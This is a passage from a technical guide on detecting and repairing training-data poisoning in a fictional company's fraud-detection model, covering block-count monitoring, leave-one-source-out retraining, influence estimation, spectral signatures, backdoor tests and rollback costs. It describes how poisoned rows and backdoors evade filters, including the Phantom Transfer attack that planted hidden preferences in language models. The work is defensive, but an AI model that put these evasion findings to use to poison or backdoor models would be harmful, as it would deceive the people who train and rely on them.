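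The cut-offs also ignore the number of payments. Potgieter and colleagues note that when nothing has changed, PSI multiplied by the sample size approximately follows a chi-square distribution, whose average is the number of bands minus one. With two bands and 1,000,000 payments, chance alone produces a PSI of around 0.000001, so 0.0109 is about 10,000 times what chance would produce. Small samples can instead cause false alarms. In simulations with 50 observations in ten equal bands, PSI exceeded 0.25 in 24% of cases although the population had not changed. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) adds that one small band can dominate the index and set off a false alarm, and it derives a standard error that takes sample size into account.

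A fraud team can keep the PSI formula but judge what is normal from its own values over the last few months, compared by day of the week, instead of the cut-offs. It should also calculate the index within segments. In the naive Bayes example, where the poisoning raises every score in the segment, a ten-band PSI for the segment would be well above 0.25. But if the attacker has imitated only borderline payments and the model uses boosted trees, the scores of about 2% of the segment's payments move, and the segment's PSI could stay below 0.10. A count of blocked payments is then the better alarm.

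### Forty-two blocks instead of six

The number of blocks varies from day to day even when nothing is wrong. If blocks occur independently, the typical variation is about the square root of the daily average.

| Blocks per day | Before | After | Typical daily variation before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider's segment | 6 | 42 | 2 |
| Whole company | 2,798 | 2,834 | 53 |

In the segment, the increase is about 15 times the normal variation, so anyone looking at the chart would see it on the first day. Across the company, the increase is 36 blocks, which is less than the normal variation of 53. If nothing else changed, it would take about 20 days for the increase in the company-wide total to reach three times that total's normal variation. Real blocks also come in bursts, since one fraudster may try 50 cards in an hour, so the true variation is larger than the square-root estimate.

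Some companies adjust the threshold after each retraining to keep the overall block rate constant, which makes the company-wide chart even less useful. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) simulated this in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*. After a bad retraining, their model wrongly treated membership of a segment with 30% of the customers as a sign of fraud. The overall decline rate stayed at 12.4%. Within the segment, the share of legitimate payments declined rose from 11.2% to 25.4%, while for other customers it fell to 5.3%. Neither the decline rate nor the losses from fraud set off an alarm in the next 200 batches of 1,000 payments.

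Aldridge and Krawciw's monitor raised an alarm after 13 batches without being told which segment to watch. It measures whether the model's mistakes are still mostly close calls or have become confident errors. They suggest running it on chargebacks, but a declined payment can't lead to a chargeback. A company would need another way to learn whether some of those payments were fraudulent, such as letting a random sample of flagged payments through.

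### Watching thousands of segments

The team does not know which segment an attacker will choose, so it has to watch many. Suppose the company follows 5,000 segments, each about the size of the email provider's, and raises an alarm when a day's blocks reach a level that chance would produce once in 1,000 days. For a segment that averages 5.6 blocks a day, that level is 15. The company would then get up to five false alarms a day, and analysts would soon stop reading them.

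The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. If the company accepts one false alarm in 100 days overall, each segment's daily risk is 0.01 ÷ 5,000, or two in a million. This raises the alarm level from 15 blocks to 20, still far below the poisoned segment's 42.

If a weaker attack only doubled the segment's blocks to about 11 a day, the 15-block alarm would take about six days on average to go off, and the 20-block alarm would take about three months. Weekly totals would help, because the doubled segment would have 78 blocks a week instead of 39, which is above an equally strict weekly limit of 72.

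A cumulative sum adds up each day's excess over the expected number, so small but persistent increases eventually trigger an alarm. *KAISEN* (2026) tested different alarm limits on models that predict disease. The lowest limit detected 41 of 48 simulated changes and produced 59 false alarms, while a limit twice as high detected 38 and produced 11. Missing three more changes to avoid 48 false alarms seems worthwhile, though a fraud team would have to repeat the test on its own data. Raising the limit had a greater downside in Aldridge and Krawciw's simulation, where going from three standard deviations to four increased the average delay from 18 batches to 35, and a limit of five missed one change in five.

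Another approach, called false-discovery-rate control, limits the share of alarms that are false instead of trying to avoid every false alarm. *A Two-stage Online Monitoring Procedure for High-Dimensional Data Streams* (2017) uses it to monitor hundreds or thousands of data streams at once. In the standard version, the company ranks the segments by how unlikely their block counts are. With a 10% limit and 5,000 segments, a segment that looks unusual on its own must have a probability below 0.1 ÷ 5,000 to raise an alarm. If 50 segments look unusual together, the 50th only has to fall below 50 times that figure. This makes the method more sensitive than Bonferroni when a bad list entry or a careless attack affects many segments. On days when nothing is wrong, it can still produce a false alarm up to one time in ten.

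Monitoring combinations of features greatly increases the number of segments. Twenty features with ten values each give 200 single segments, 19,000 pairs and 1,140,000 triples. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) keeps the work manageable by following only groups that are common in the training data and using matrix operations to calculate their results together. This leaves out small groups, which an attacker might choose for that reason. The inventory of components can help select which groups to add. If the system consults a list of email domains and a table of card ranges, then every large email provider and card issuer is worth charting separately.

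A company can also use a model to look for the segment. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) describes a Feedzai system that compares scores from roughly the last half-day with those from the three days before. When the difference is unusually large, the system trains boosted trees to tell the recent payments from the earlier ones, then lists the features and payments that best distinguish the two periods. Data scientists reviewed 100 reports from a test on more than 22 million transactions. About half of the reports were controls from periods without an alarm. The reviewers rated the reports from real alarms as more credible, but overall they did not see significantly clearer patterns in them.

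The short comparison window suits sudden changes but would miss slow poisoning, which shifts the earlier scores along with the recent ones. Releasing a new model also caused a large jump in the scores, so a company that retrains every night would have to allow for these jumps. It could apply the method to blocked payments only. The email provider's share of those rises from 0.2% to 1.5%, which is easier to find than a change among 1,000,000 payments.

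### Letting some flagged payments through

None of these signals gives the true false-positive rate. To measure it, the company has to allow a small random sample of flagged payments and wait to see which turn out to be fraud. This is the least biased measure available because the sample is random. Appeals and complaints come only from customers who make the effort, and analysts' verdicts depend on what they believe about the score.

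Suppose the fictional company lets through 1% of its flagged payments. Of the 2,798 it flags each day, about 28 proceed, and 20 of those are genuine. After 30 days it has let through about 840, 600 of them genuine. Each represents 100 flagged payments, so the company estimates that it flags 2,000 genuine payments a day, with a margin of error of about 86. That puts the false-positive rate between 0.19% and 0.21%.

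The company would let through eight frauds a day. At an invented average of €100 each, it would lose about €290,000 a year, less whatever it earns on the 20 genuine payments a day it would otherwise have refused. Capping the payment amount would reduce the loss, but the estimate would then not cover payments above the cap.

The details of the draw matter:

- The system should draw the random number at the moment it flags the payment, before any analyst sees it, and should include payments blocked by rules as well as by the model. Otherwise a bad list entry in a blocking rule would never appear in the sample.
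- Repeated attempts by the same customer belong together. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud system, recommends allowing or blocking the whole checkout session, because the statistics assume independent events.
- The system has to record the score, the probability of being let through and the original decision.

Manapat also suggests letting through more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores, which are nearly all fraud. Each payment let through is then weighted by one divided by its probability of being let through. This approach saves money but makes the estimate less stable. At Stripe, a payment let through with a probability of one in 10,000 counted as 10,000 payments, so the charts jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window. Poisoning is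 another reason to avoid very low probabilities, because a tampered list or a backdoor may give honest customers very high scores. A minimum probability of, say, 0.5% would keep some of their payments in the sample.

A 1% sample is too small to monitor one segment. Even after the poisoning, it would include a payment from the email provider's customers only every two or three days. Once the block count triggers an alert, the company can increase the rate in that segment to 25% for a week, which gives about 73 payments. About 70 of them are genuine if the blocks are mistaken, while about 66 are fraudulent, at a cost of around €6,600, if the segment has been hit by a wave of fraud. Ant International's figures on reporting delays suggest that about 43 of those 66 would be reported within 30 days, compared with two or three if the blocks were mistaken, so the company can distinguish the two cases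 long before it has all the labels.

Some blocks, such as those required by sanctions law, cannot be part of the experiment. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), a paper from Meta, notes that regulations or product design often rule out such experiments, and proposes a statistical substitute. It uses the outcomes of allowed payments with similar predicted risk to estimate how many blocked payments were fraudulent. On the ULB card data, estimates of the fraud share among 100 blocked payments were off by 3.3 percentage points on average with the best method and 9.8 with the worst. In simulations, the worst method was off by more than 40 points. However, the substitute learns from the same labels as the fraud model, so if someone has planted false fraud labels in a segment, it may wrongly indicate that the blocked payments were fraudulent.

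### Finding out what changed

The quickest way to narrow down the cause is to rescore a few hundred of the suspiciously blocked payments, changing one part of the system at a time.

1. Rescore them with everything as it was. If the results differ from the recorded scores, the software or the stored data has changed since the decision.
2. Apply the old threshold to the recorded scores.
3. Put back the old reference lists and recalculate the features that depend on them.
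4. Use a model from before the blocks began.

If one of these changes stops the blocks, the team knows which part to investigate. If the payments are still blocked with all the old parts in place, either the payments themselves have changed or the tampering predates those parts.

This requires the company to store each payment's features as they were at the time, along with the versions of the model, lists, rules and packages. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend also recording an outside supplier's model version with every decision, so that nobody mistakes a supplier's update for a change in fraud.

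| Cause | Expected pattern | Quickest test |
|---|---|---|
| Real fraud wave | Blocks and confirmed frauds rise together, often around a few merchants, cards or devices | Ask 50 randomly chosen cardholders whether they made the payment |
| Change in customer behaviour | The segment's payments look different, as in a sale or holiday season; old and new models both block more | Score last month's payments with today's model; the block rate should be normal |
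| Broken data feed | A sudden jump at one moment; one feature is missing, constant or on the wrong scale | Recalculate the feature from the raw data and rescore |
| Changed threshold | Blocks jump but scores do not | Apply the old threshold to today's scores |
| Bad reference-list entry | Blocks start just after a list update and share one domain, address or card range | Rescore the same payments with the old list |
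| Compromised package | Scores change after a software rebuild, or stay normal while servers make unexplained connections | Score the same inputs with the same model on a clean machine with the old packages |
| Poisoned training data | Blocks start or grow after retraining, often in one segment; inputs, lists and threshold are unchanged | Rescore the same payments with an older model; the extra blocks should disappear |

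A replaced pretrained model can produce almost the same pattern as a bad list entry, and rescoring with the saved weights will expose it.

Rescoring payments with an older model does not prove poisoning, because a new model that has correctly learned about a new kind of fraud will also block payments that the older one allowed. The team can check by asking the cardholders. If nearly all of them made the payments themselves, the new model is wrong about those payments, but the cause may still be innocent, such as a faulty labelling script or a change in the training software. To separate the effects of data and software, the team can retrain twice on an isolated machine, once with the new data and old software and once with the old data and new software. If the new data is responsible, someone has to examine its rows.

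Timing is weak evidence of poisoning. CPO Magazine's *CISA, NSA, FBI Issue New Guidelines on AI Data Security* reports a rule of thumb from American security agencies that a slow decline suggests drift and a sharp change suggests poisoning. But a broken feed, a changed threshold or an accidental error in a list can also cause a sharp change, and an attacker who plants a few rows a night can cause a slow decline. Knowing when the blocks began is most useful for checking which updates came just before.

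A drift alarm should not trigger retraining automatically. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that an attacker can inject unusual data during a quiet period to make a drift detector raise a false alarm. If the company responds by retraining on its latest payments, it trains the model on the attacker's data.

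## Searching data and models for the poison

Once rescoring has pointed to the training data, someone has to find the bad rows, which at the fictional company are 400 among 10,000,000. An analyst who read 1,000 rows at random would have a 96% chance of missing all 400. It makes sense to start with the methods that take the least effort, which also give the clearest answers.

### Comparing files with saved copies

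The team first computes the checksum of every file used in the suspect training run and compares it with the one on record. If a checksum has changed, the team compares the file line by line with the saved copy to see what is different. This takes minutes and suits files that should never change, such as a downloaded dataset. It fails if the company kept no copy, or if the file was already poisoned when it arrived.

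The company's own training table changes every night, so a different checksum doesn't indicate tampering. The team can instead compare the record of the same past payment in two versions of the table. A label may properly change from "genuine" to "fraud" when a dispute arrives, so the suspicious changes are those that no dispute or analyst's verdict explains.

Defenders can catch some attacks with simple totals. Mohus and colleagues grade attacks by what a defender must know about the clean data to notice them. Adding 400 rows changes the row count, and changing the email provider on 400 rows changes the counts in one column. Swapping providers between frauds and genuine payments changes neither, so the defender has to compare how often pairs of feature values occur together. A model with 87 features has 3,741 pairs of features to check, and one with 432 has 93,096. A fraud team can start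 with far fewer, because poison meant to block customers has to link a feature or combination of features to the fraud label. Comparing each feature with the label takes only 87 checks for the smaller model, though it can miss an attack that uses a combination.

### Retraining with one source left out

A company without a clean copy can still find out which source is responsible:

1. List the sources of training rows, such as chargebacks, analysts' verdicts, fraud cases shared by other companies, and generated rows.
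2. Train one model on everything and one without each source, using the same settings.
3. Score the same recent payments with every model and count the blocks in each segment.
4. Look for a source whose removal cuts blocks much more in one segment than elsewhere.

Suppose the 400 rows arrived in a file of shared fraud cases. The results, invented here, might look like this:

| Source left out | Blocks a day in the email provider's segment | Blocks a day in the whole company |
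|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 2,834 |
| Chargebacks | 17 | 1,130 |
| Analysts' verdicts | 40 | 2,690 |
| Shared fraud cases | 7 | 2,720 |
| Generated rows | 43 | 2,900 |

Training the model without chargebacks removes most of its examples of real fraud and cuts blocked payments by 60% everywhere, so the team can't tell from that drop whether the data is poisoned. Training it without the shared cases cuts blocked payments by 4% across the company but by 83% in the segment, so the team should examine the shared cases.

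The method needs one training run per source. All five models would be ready within a working day at the speed Stripe reports, which is under two hours a run. The team also has to rebuild whatever it derived from the omitted source, including category encodings and synthetic frauds, or copies of the poison will stay in the data. Training a few times on the full data shows how much the counts vary by chance.

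This test can miss poison that is in two sources. If each source contained 400 false frauds, removing one source would still leave the segment's odds of fraud 21 times too high. A company that labels the transactions it blocks as fraud has the same problem, because the false labels have spread into its own records.

Once the team has a suspect source, it can divide the source into batches by date or uploader and repeat the test, leaving out half of the remaining batches each time. If one of 1,000 batches holds the poison, about ten retrainings will find it. Kure and colleagues summarise a 2017 method by Baracaldo and colleagues that also uses the recorded origin of rows to filter out malicious ones, but they note that such detailed records may not always be available.

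### Checking labels against similar payments

A nearest-neighbour check compares each row with the rows most similar to it, often the closest five, and flags it if most of them carry the opposite label. The check needs no clean data, but the team has to decide how to measure similarity between amounts, countries and devices. Checking every pair among 10,000,000 rows would take 50 trillion comparisons. Checking only the 10,400 rows labelled "fraud" against all the others cuts that to about 100 billion.

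Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, tested this check on 870,514 apps. The labels recorded whether each app had disappeared from the store, which is an unreliable sign that Google had removed it for breaking the rules. The researchers compared three detectors:

- The neighbour check flagged 27% of the apps.
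- An isolation forest, which looks for rows that a few random splits separate from the rest, flagged 5%, a share the researchers set in advance.
- A simple classifier, which flagged apps whose labels contradicted its predictions, flagged 30%.

All three detectors agreed on only 7,598 apps, or 0.9%. Many of those labels were probably wrong, because a model trained only on such apps made reversed predictions on the rest of the data. The list of flagged apps was therefore worth reading, but deleting them never improved the XGBoost model that the researchers were trying to clean, and the more they deleted, the worse it became.

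Poison is even harder to find in fraud data. Real frauds are rare and often resemble genuine payments, so a check that compares each row's label with those of its nearest neighbours wrongly flags many of them. The same check misses planted rows that resemble one another, because their nearest neighbours are other planted rows with the same label.

Confident learning, a standard method for finding label errors, has a similar weakness. It scores each row with a model trained on other rows, then flags a row labeled "fraud" if its fraud score is lower than the average for genuine payments. At the fictional company, that average is about 0.1%. A planted everyday purchase scores about 2.1% because the model has learned from the other planted rows, so the method doesn't flag it.

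Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, found that no detector was best in every test. The most consistent one averaged the model's predictions over all of training, including the early rounds, when the model has not yet memorised wrong labels. Their credit-card data had one fraud for every two genuine payments, so their ranking may not hold where only one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent.

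### Rejecting data that harms a trusted test set

Reject on negative impact (RONI) tests whether a batch of training data makes a model less accurate. The team trains one model with the batch and another without it, then runs both on payments whose labels it trusts. If the model trained with the batch makes more errors, the team rejects the batch.

Errors need to be measured by segment because the poison barely changes overall accuracy. The 400 planted rows cause 36 extra wrongful blocks among 1,000,000 payments, which lowers accuracy by less than 0.004 percentage points. Among 1,000 genuine payments from the segment, they raise wrongful blocks from about 2 to 20. The trusted set therefore needs enough payments from every segment that matters. Old payments that nobody disputed within 120 days are an easy source, provided the company stores them where an intruder in the training database can't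 alter them.

RONI has to test rows in batches. Testing 10,000,000 rows individually at two hours each would take about 2,300 years, and removing one planted row would lower the segment's odds of fraud by only 0.2%. In their spam-filter study, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues found that RONI caught the dictionary attack, in which each email did broad damage, but missed the focused attack, which targeted a future message that was not in the test set.

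RONI can also reject genuine examples of new fraud. If the trusted payments date from spring and a new kind of fraud began in autumn, the test counts the false alarms that the new rows cause but none of the frauds they help to catch.

### Tracing a wrong decision back to training rows

Influence estimation is a search for the training rows that contributed most to the score of one wrongly blocked payment. One way to measure a row's contribution is to remove the row, retrain the model and see how the score changes, but this is as slow as testing single rows with RONI.

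Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, developed a shortcut called BoostIn. It keeps the splits of the trained trees fixed and estimates how each row changed the leaf values. A row counts only in trees where it shares a leaf with the blocked payment. Its effect on that leaf is proportional to:

(g + hθ) ÷ (H + λ)

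g is the row's score minus its label, h is its score × (1 − score), and θ is the leaf value before multiplying by the learning rate. H and λ are the same as in XGBoost's formula for leaf values. BoostIn weights this effect by how strongly the payment's loss responds to a change in its score, then sums the results over all trees.

In the first tree of the earlier example, the segment's leaf had θ = 18.7 and H + λ = 21.4, and every row started with a score of 0.1%. The formula gives −0.046 for a row labelled "fraud" and +0.0009 for a genuine one, so each fraud label raises the score about 50 times as much as a genuine label lowers it. For a wrongly blocked payment in this leaf, the segment's 420 fraud rows rank highest, and 400 of them are planted. The estimate cannot separate the planted rows from the 20 real frauds, but a person reading the list would soon see that most were false.

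Brophy and colleagues tested several methods for estimating how much each training row influences a prediction, using 22 datasets and four packages for boosted trees. BoostIn did as well as or better than the others in most tests and ran over 10,000 times faster than the previous leading method. Retraining the model without each row in turn reliably found the single most influential row but was poor at finding influential groups. Removing the two rows this method ranked highest changed the prediction less, on average, than removing only the first, because even one deletion can change the structure of the trees.

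A much simpler method did about as well at finding wrong labels in general. It lists the rows with the highest loss, meaning those whose labels the model gave the lowest probability. But the researchers had flipped 40% of the labels at random, and concentrated poison has a lower loss. A planted row that scores 2.1% has a loss of 3.9, while a real fraud that the model missed with a score of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9, so the real fraud would rank higher on the list.

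A team can also measure each row's influence on its own prediction, which is high when the model has memorised the row. Myrtakis (2025) found in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* that this measure identified wrong labels in images and tables, but that no influence measure identified anomalous rows with correct labels. Influence methods may therefore miss poison that changes features but not labels, unless the team starts its search from a payment that the poison affected.

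Starting from the payment is also the best hope when only a few rows are poisoned, because no company-wide statistic would reveal them. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports how often a few planted rows changed one chosen prediction. On a credit dataset, a single row was always enough for a random forest. For CatBoost, a package for boosted trees, one row worked 20% of the time and five rows worked 97%.

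### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Another way to search for poisoned examples is to examine a neural network's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes an input. Poisoned examples often produce similar activations because the network has learned to recognise whatever they share.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes the two standard methods. Both start by collecting the activations of all training examples with the same label.

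To use spectral signatures, the team subtracts the average activation from each example's activation and finds the direction in which the examples differ most. Each example's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction, and the highest scorers are the suspects. The usual settings assume that the defender knows the share of poisoned examples, and they remove 1.5 times that share. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that, for models of program code, the common settings were not the best in about two-thirds of attack scenarios.

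In activation clustering, the team compresses each example's activations to about ten numbers and divides the examples into two groups. The method produces two groups even from clean data, so the team needs a rule for deciding when the smaller one is suspicious. The 2026 study's rule flags the smaller group only if it contains at most 35% of the examples, and some false alarms on clean data are still expected.

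A company could use either method on the network that reads passports if it has the training images. The 2020 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* points out that defenders often don't have the poisoned data, because the attacker has no reason to hand it over. The company can at least search the images it used to train the network further.

Boosted trees have no layers, so they have no activations. The nearest equivalent is the list of leaves that a payment reaches, one per tree. Brophy and colleagues use shared leaves to measure how similar two rows are, and a team could try clustering fraud rows by that measure. But they developed it to estimate influence and did not test whether such clusters expose poison.

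The evidence for spectral signatures is mixed, even on neural models for tabular data. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) found that they clearly separated poisoned rows from clean ones. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) used an attack designed to be less conspicuous, and the same defence failed in more than 75% of cases. Success against a crude attack is therefore weak evidence that the method would stop a careful one.

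### When only the finished model is available

A company that licenses a fraud model or downloads a neural network usually has no training data to search, but it can test the model. A common test for neural networks looks for a small change that makes a whole group of clean inputs switch to one class. If switching inputs to one class takes a much smaller change than switching them to the others, the model may have a backdoor. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a version of this test that needs a separate clean dataset.

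Neural Cleanse, a well-known test of this kind, raises an alarm if a class's anomaly score exceeds 2. None of the backdoored tabular models that Tajalli and colleagues tested reached that score. The test could not have worked on models with only two classes, because it divides a class's distance from the median by 1.48 times the median of those distances. With two classes, the median is their midpoint, so both are equally far from it and score 1 ÷ 1.48, or about 0.67, whatever the model has learned. Nearly all the two-class results are close to 0.67. Checking a fraud model that chooses between "fraud" and "genuine" therefore requires a different test.

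How well these tests work also depends on how much of the training data is poisoned. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports detection rates of 66% to 98% for an existing detector on image models with 10% poisoned data, and 88% to 100% for an improved version. Rates were much lower with less poison, and the fictional company's poison makes up only 0.004% of its data.

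Boosted trees are easier to inspect because people can read them. The bank model with 250 trees, each up to six questions deep, has at most 16,000 leaves. An analyst can run a month of payments through the model and list the leaves that raise scores sharply but that almost no payment reaches. A backdoor would probably be on the list, along with leaves that describe rare but real frauds.

For any model, the team can take known genuine payments, change only the email provider or card issuer, and score them again. A large jump in score for one provider or issuer is a reason to ask the supplier for evidence. This test finds poisoned segments but is likely to miss a backdoor triggered only by an unusual combination of values.

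### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer*, published in February 2026, is the strongest recent warning against relying on filters. The researchers told a language model to admire a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to ordinary questions. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed favourable to it, then trained other models on the rest. Those models often named the target when asked for their favourite religion or country.

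None of 11 data-level defences reliably stopped the attack. The main filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers, even when the filter was a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked. One model named Catholicism in 66% of its answers after the researchers deleted a random tenth of the training data. The figure was 56% after activation clustering and 72% after spectral signatures.

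The result doesn't apply directly to fraud data. In most of the experiments, every training example was poisoned, and the attack's strength depended on the poisoned share. The researchers suspect that the preference is transmitted through subtle choices of wording, which the trained models already associate with the target. A payment row has no wording, and its fraud label is visible. The result applies more directly to a bank that trains a language model to suggest labels to its analysts.

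In fraud data, too, every row can look plausible on its own. Swapped email providers and real frauds committed with stolen cards would both pass a row-by-row filter, so passing the filter is weak evidence that the data is clean. The researchers recommend also checking where the data came from and testing the model after training. They exposed the simple version of the attack by asking their models directly about preferences, but this worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

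### Detection rates and false alarms

The best published detection rates are for images. *SCR* (2026) tested a new method on three image collections, and *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) looked for wrong labels on handwritten digits. In the second study, wrong labels were harder to separate from correct ones on chest X-rays. The rates for tabular data come from Tajalli and colleagues, who tried isolation forests and DBSCAN, a method that treats rows outside dense groups as outliers.

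| Method | Data | Bad examples found | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SCR* | Images | At least 98% | Under 2% on average |
| Influence functions | Handwritten digits | Over 90% | Under 1% |
| Isolation forest | Census records | 0 of 520 | 2% |
| DBSCAN | Census records | 18% | 56% |
| DBSCAN | Forest records | 23% | 14% |
| Word-frequency filter in *Phantom Transfer* | Text | 4–5% | 4% |

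On the census records, DBSCAN flagged clean rows three times as often as poisoned ones, so it was worse than choosing rows at random.

Even with the best rates, the fictional company would have many clean rows to sort through. A detector that found 98% of the planted rows and flagged 2% of the clean ones would return 392 planted rows and about 200,000 clean ones. If the team searched only rows labelled "fraud", where poison meant to block customers usually is, the same detector would return 392 planted rows and about 200 real frauds. People could review those 592 rows, but deleting them all would remove 2% of the real fraud examples from the training data.

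### New fraud can look like poison

Suppose thieves find that the small email provider doesn't verify new customers, and they open 400 accounts there. The training data gains 400 similar rows in one segment, all labelled "fraud". These rows look just like poison in the tests: training without their source makes the extra blocks disappear, influence estimation ranks the rows at the top, and clustering may group them together. If software deletes them automatically, the model loses the examples most useful for detecting this fraud.

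Filters are especially dangerous when one class is rare. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority class might disappear from a filtered dataset. At the fictional company, a filter that removed the most unusual 0.1% of rows would delete 10,000 rows, equal to the total number of real frauds.

Correct labels can also look wrong because the labels around them are wrong. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) notes that undiscovered frauds carry the label "genuine" and that these errors depend on the case and its neighbourhood. When investigators find the first fraud in a ring, its nearest neighbours may be undiscovered frauds. A check that compares each label with its neighbours' labels would then flag the one correct label as wrong.

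The team should therefore treat a flagged group as a lead and find out where it came from before removing anything. Labels for real fraud usually come from many cardholders and several banks, and each has a dispute behind it. Planted labels may come from the same login or upload, be entered within a few minutes on one night, or have no dispute behind them.

Reviewers then need to check a random sample of the 400 suspicious rows, perhaps 50, by contacting the cardholders or reading the dispute files. They should not see the model's score. Mixing in 50 fraud rows from outside the group would show how often ordinary fraud labels are wrong. If most of the suspicious sample is false, the team has good reason to set the group aside, keeping a copy in case it is mistaken. If all 50 suspicious labels are correct, the team can be about 95% confident that at most 24 of the 400 labels (6%) are false.

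If a criminal has poisoned the segment by committing real fraud with stolen cards, the rows will pass both the provenance check and the review. Deleting those rows would make the data less accurate, so the company has to protect the segment's honest customers in another way.

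## Unlocking customers and repairing the model

Finding all 400 planted rows may take days, and in the meantime the poisoned model goes on blocking the email provider's customers. The fictional company can stop most of the harm within hours, before it knows who planted the rows or how. It makes sense to work in this order:

1. Save the evidence that later steps would overwrite.
2. Stop the wrongful blocks.
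3. Find the affected customers, restore their access and compensate them.
4. Clean the data, retrain the model and release it in stages.

Somebody also has to start on the reports to authorities straight away, because some of the deadlines are only hours long.

### Saving the evidence

The company's nightly jobs are the biggest threat to the evidence because they copy new versions of the reference lists, rebuild the software, generate new synthetic frauds and replace the model. An engineer should pause these jobs, then copy the live model, its training table, the lists, the installed packages, the access logs and the record of every decision since the blocks began. The engineer should then store the copies and their checksums where the suspect accounts cannot write to them.

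Pausing retraining also keeps the model's wrongful blocks from entering the training data as new fraud labels. The pause has to be short, because an ageing model misses new kinds of fraud.

### Stopping the wrongful blocks

The mildest measure is to replace blocks and freezes in the segment with an extra identity check, such as 3D Secure. Suppose 90% of honest customers and 10% of fraudsters pass the check. Of the 40 genuine payments that the poisoned model flags each day, 36 go through and four fail, the same number the model wrongly blocked each day before the attack. About one fraud in the segment gets through every five days. Both pass rates are invented, but a company can calculate its own from past checks.

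The check used to unlock customers must not rely on the suspect component. If someone has poisoned the image model that reads passports, asking locked-out customers for a photograph of their passport only repeats the error. Asking them to confirm their identity in an app on a phone they have used for months would avoid this.

Analysts can also review the flagged payments by hand. Jagtiani and colleagues assume 15 minutes per alert at a hypothetical bank. At that rate, reviewing the segment's 42 flagged payments would take about ten hours a day, but reviewing all 2,834 across the company would require 89 full-time analysts. Manual review suits frozen accounts better than purchases, because shoppers will not wait at the checkout for a review.

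If the rescoring pointed to a reference list, the company can delete the false entry or reload the last clean copy. Switching off the whole list is riskier. In the earlier example, 5% of frauds came from disposable email addresses, so without the list the company might miss up to 50 more frauds a day.

The quickest remedy for poisoned training data is usually to roll back to the last known good model, since there is no single entry to delete.

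### What a rollback costs

Suppose the company rolls back to the last known good model, which catches 75% of fraud instead of 80% because it has not learned the newest fraud methods. With 1,000 frauds a day, 50 more succeed, costing €7,500 a day at an average of €150 each, but the rollback avoids 36 wrongful blocks a day. Over 30 days, the company would lose €225,000 to avoid 1,080 wrongful blocks, or about €208 per block. The rollback is therefore worthwhile only if the average wrongful block does more than €208 of harm.

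This figure depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Change in the assumptions | Cost of avoiding one wrongful block |
|---|---|
| None | €208 |
| The average fraud is €100, as in the let-through example | €139 |
| An identity check already rescues 90% of the wrongly flagged payments | €2,083 |
| Poisoning has raised the whole company's false-positive rate to 1% | €0.94 |
| The older model scores only the affected segment | About €2 |
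| The older model's false-positive rate outside the segment is 0.21%, not 0.2% | The rollback causes more wrongful blocks than it avoids |

Using the older model only for the affected segment costs little because the segment has only about two frauds a day. Even if the poisoned model catches every fraud and the older one misses a quarter, the company misses one extra fraud every two days and loses an average of €75 a day. This is the best choice when the team knows which segment is affected. The team still has to watch the other segments, and thieves who notice the weaker model may switch to the email provider.

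The harm per block depends mainly on whether the system stops one payment or freezes a whole account. A shopper whose coat purchase fails may just use another card, so the company loses a few euros of profit and the customer loses a minute. A frozen account can mean unpaid rent, late fees and hours on the phone, so its cost can easily exceed €208. Freezes also accumulate, so if the system wrongly freezes 36 more accounts a day for a week each, about 250 more people are without their money at any time.

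A company that counts only its own losses will choose wrongly, because customers bear most of the harm from a freeze. It should quantify that harm in advance, when nobody is under pressure to justify keeping the newer model.

### When the older model has the same fault

Rolling back to an older model fails if that model also depends on the poisoned component. A model from last spring that looks up email domains in today's tampered list will make the same mistake as the current one. So will one that uses freshly calculated category encodings or loads the latest version of a pretrained network. The company has to restore the old lists, encodings and weights along with the old model.

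Restoring an earlier model may also not go back far enough. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns that the effects of poisoning may stay hidden until a major failure. Suppose an attacker planted ten rows a night for 40 nights. In the naive Bayes example, last week's model would have been trained on 330 of the 400 rows, and would put the segment's odds of fraud 17.5 times too high, compared with 21 times for the current model. A model from 20 nights ago would still put them 11 times too high.

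Having several models does not help if they share their data. A backup fraud model trained on the same poisoned table would err in the same direction, as Zillow's pricing models did.

Before relying on a rollback, the team can test it by rescoring the wrongly blocked payments with the complete old system. If that system still blocks them, the team has to try an earlier version or use handwritten rules and identity checks until it has a clean model.

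### Finding everyone affected

The company can find the affected customers by rescoring its past decisions with a clean model and clean lists, starting from the earliest date the poison could have taken effect. If it waited for complaints instead, it would miss most of these customers.

In 30 days, the poisoned model blocked about 1,260 payments in the segment. A clean model would have blocked about 168 of them. Of the other 1,092, about 1,080 were genuine and 12 were fraudulent. Unlocking everyone in this group would help 90 honest payers for each fraudster. An identity check at the next login would stop some of the fraudsters.

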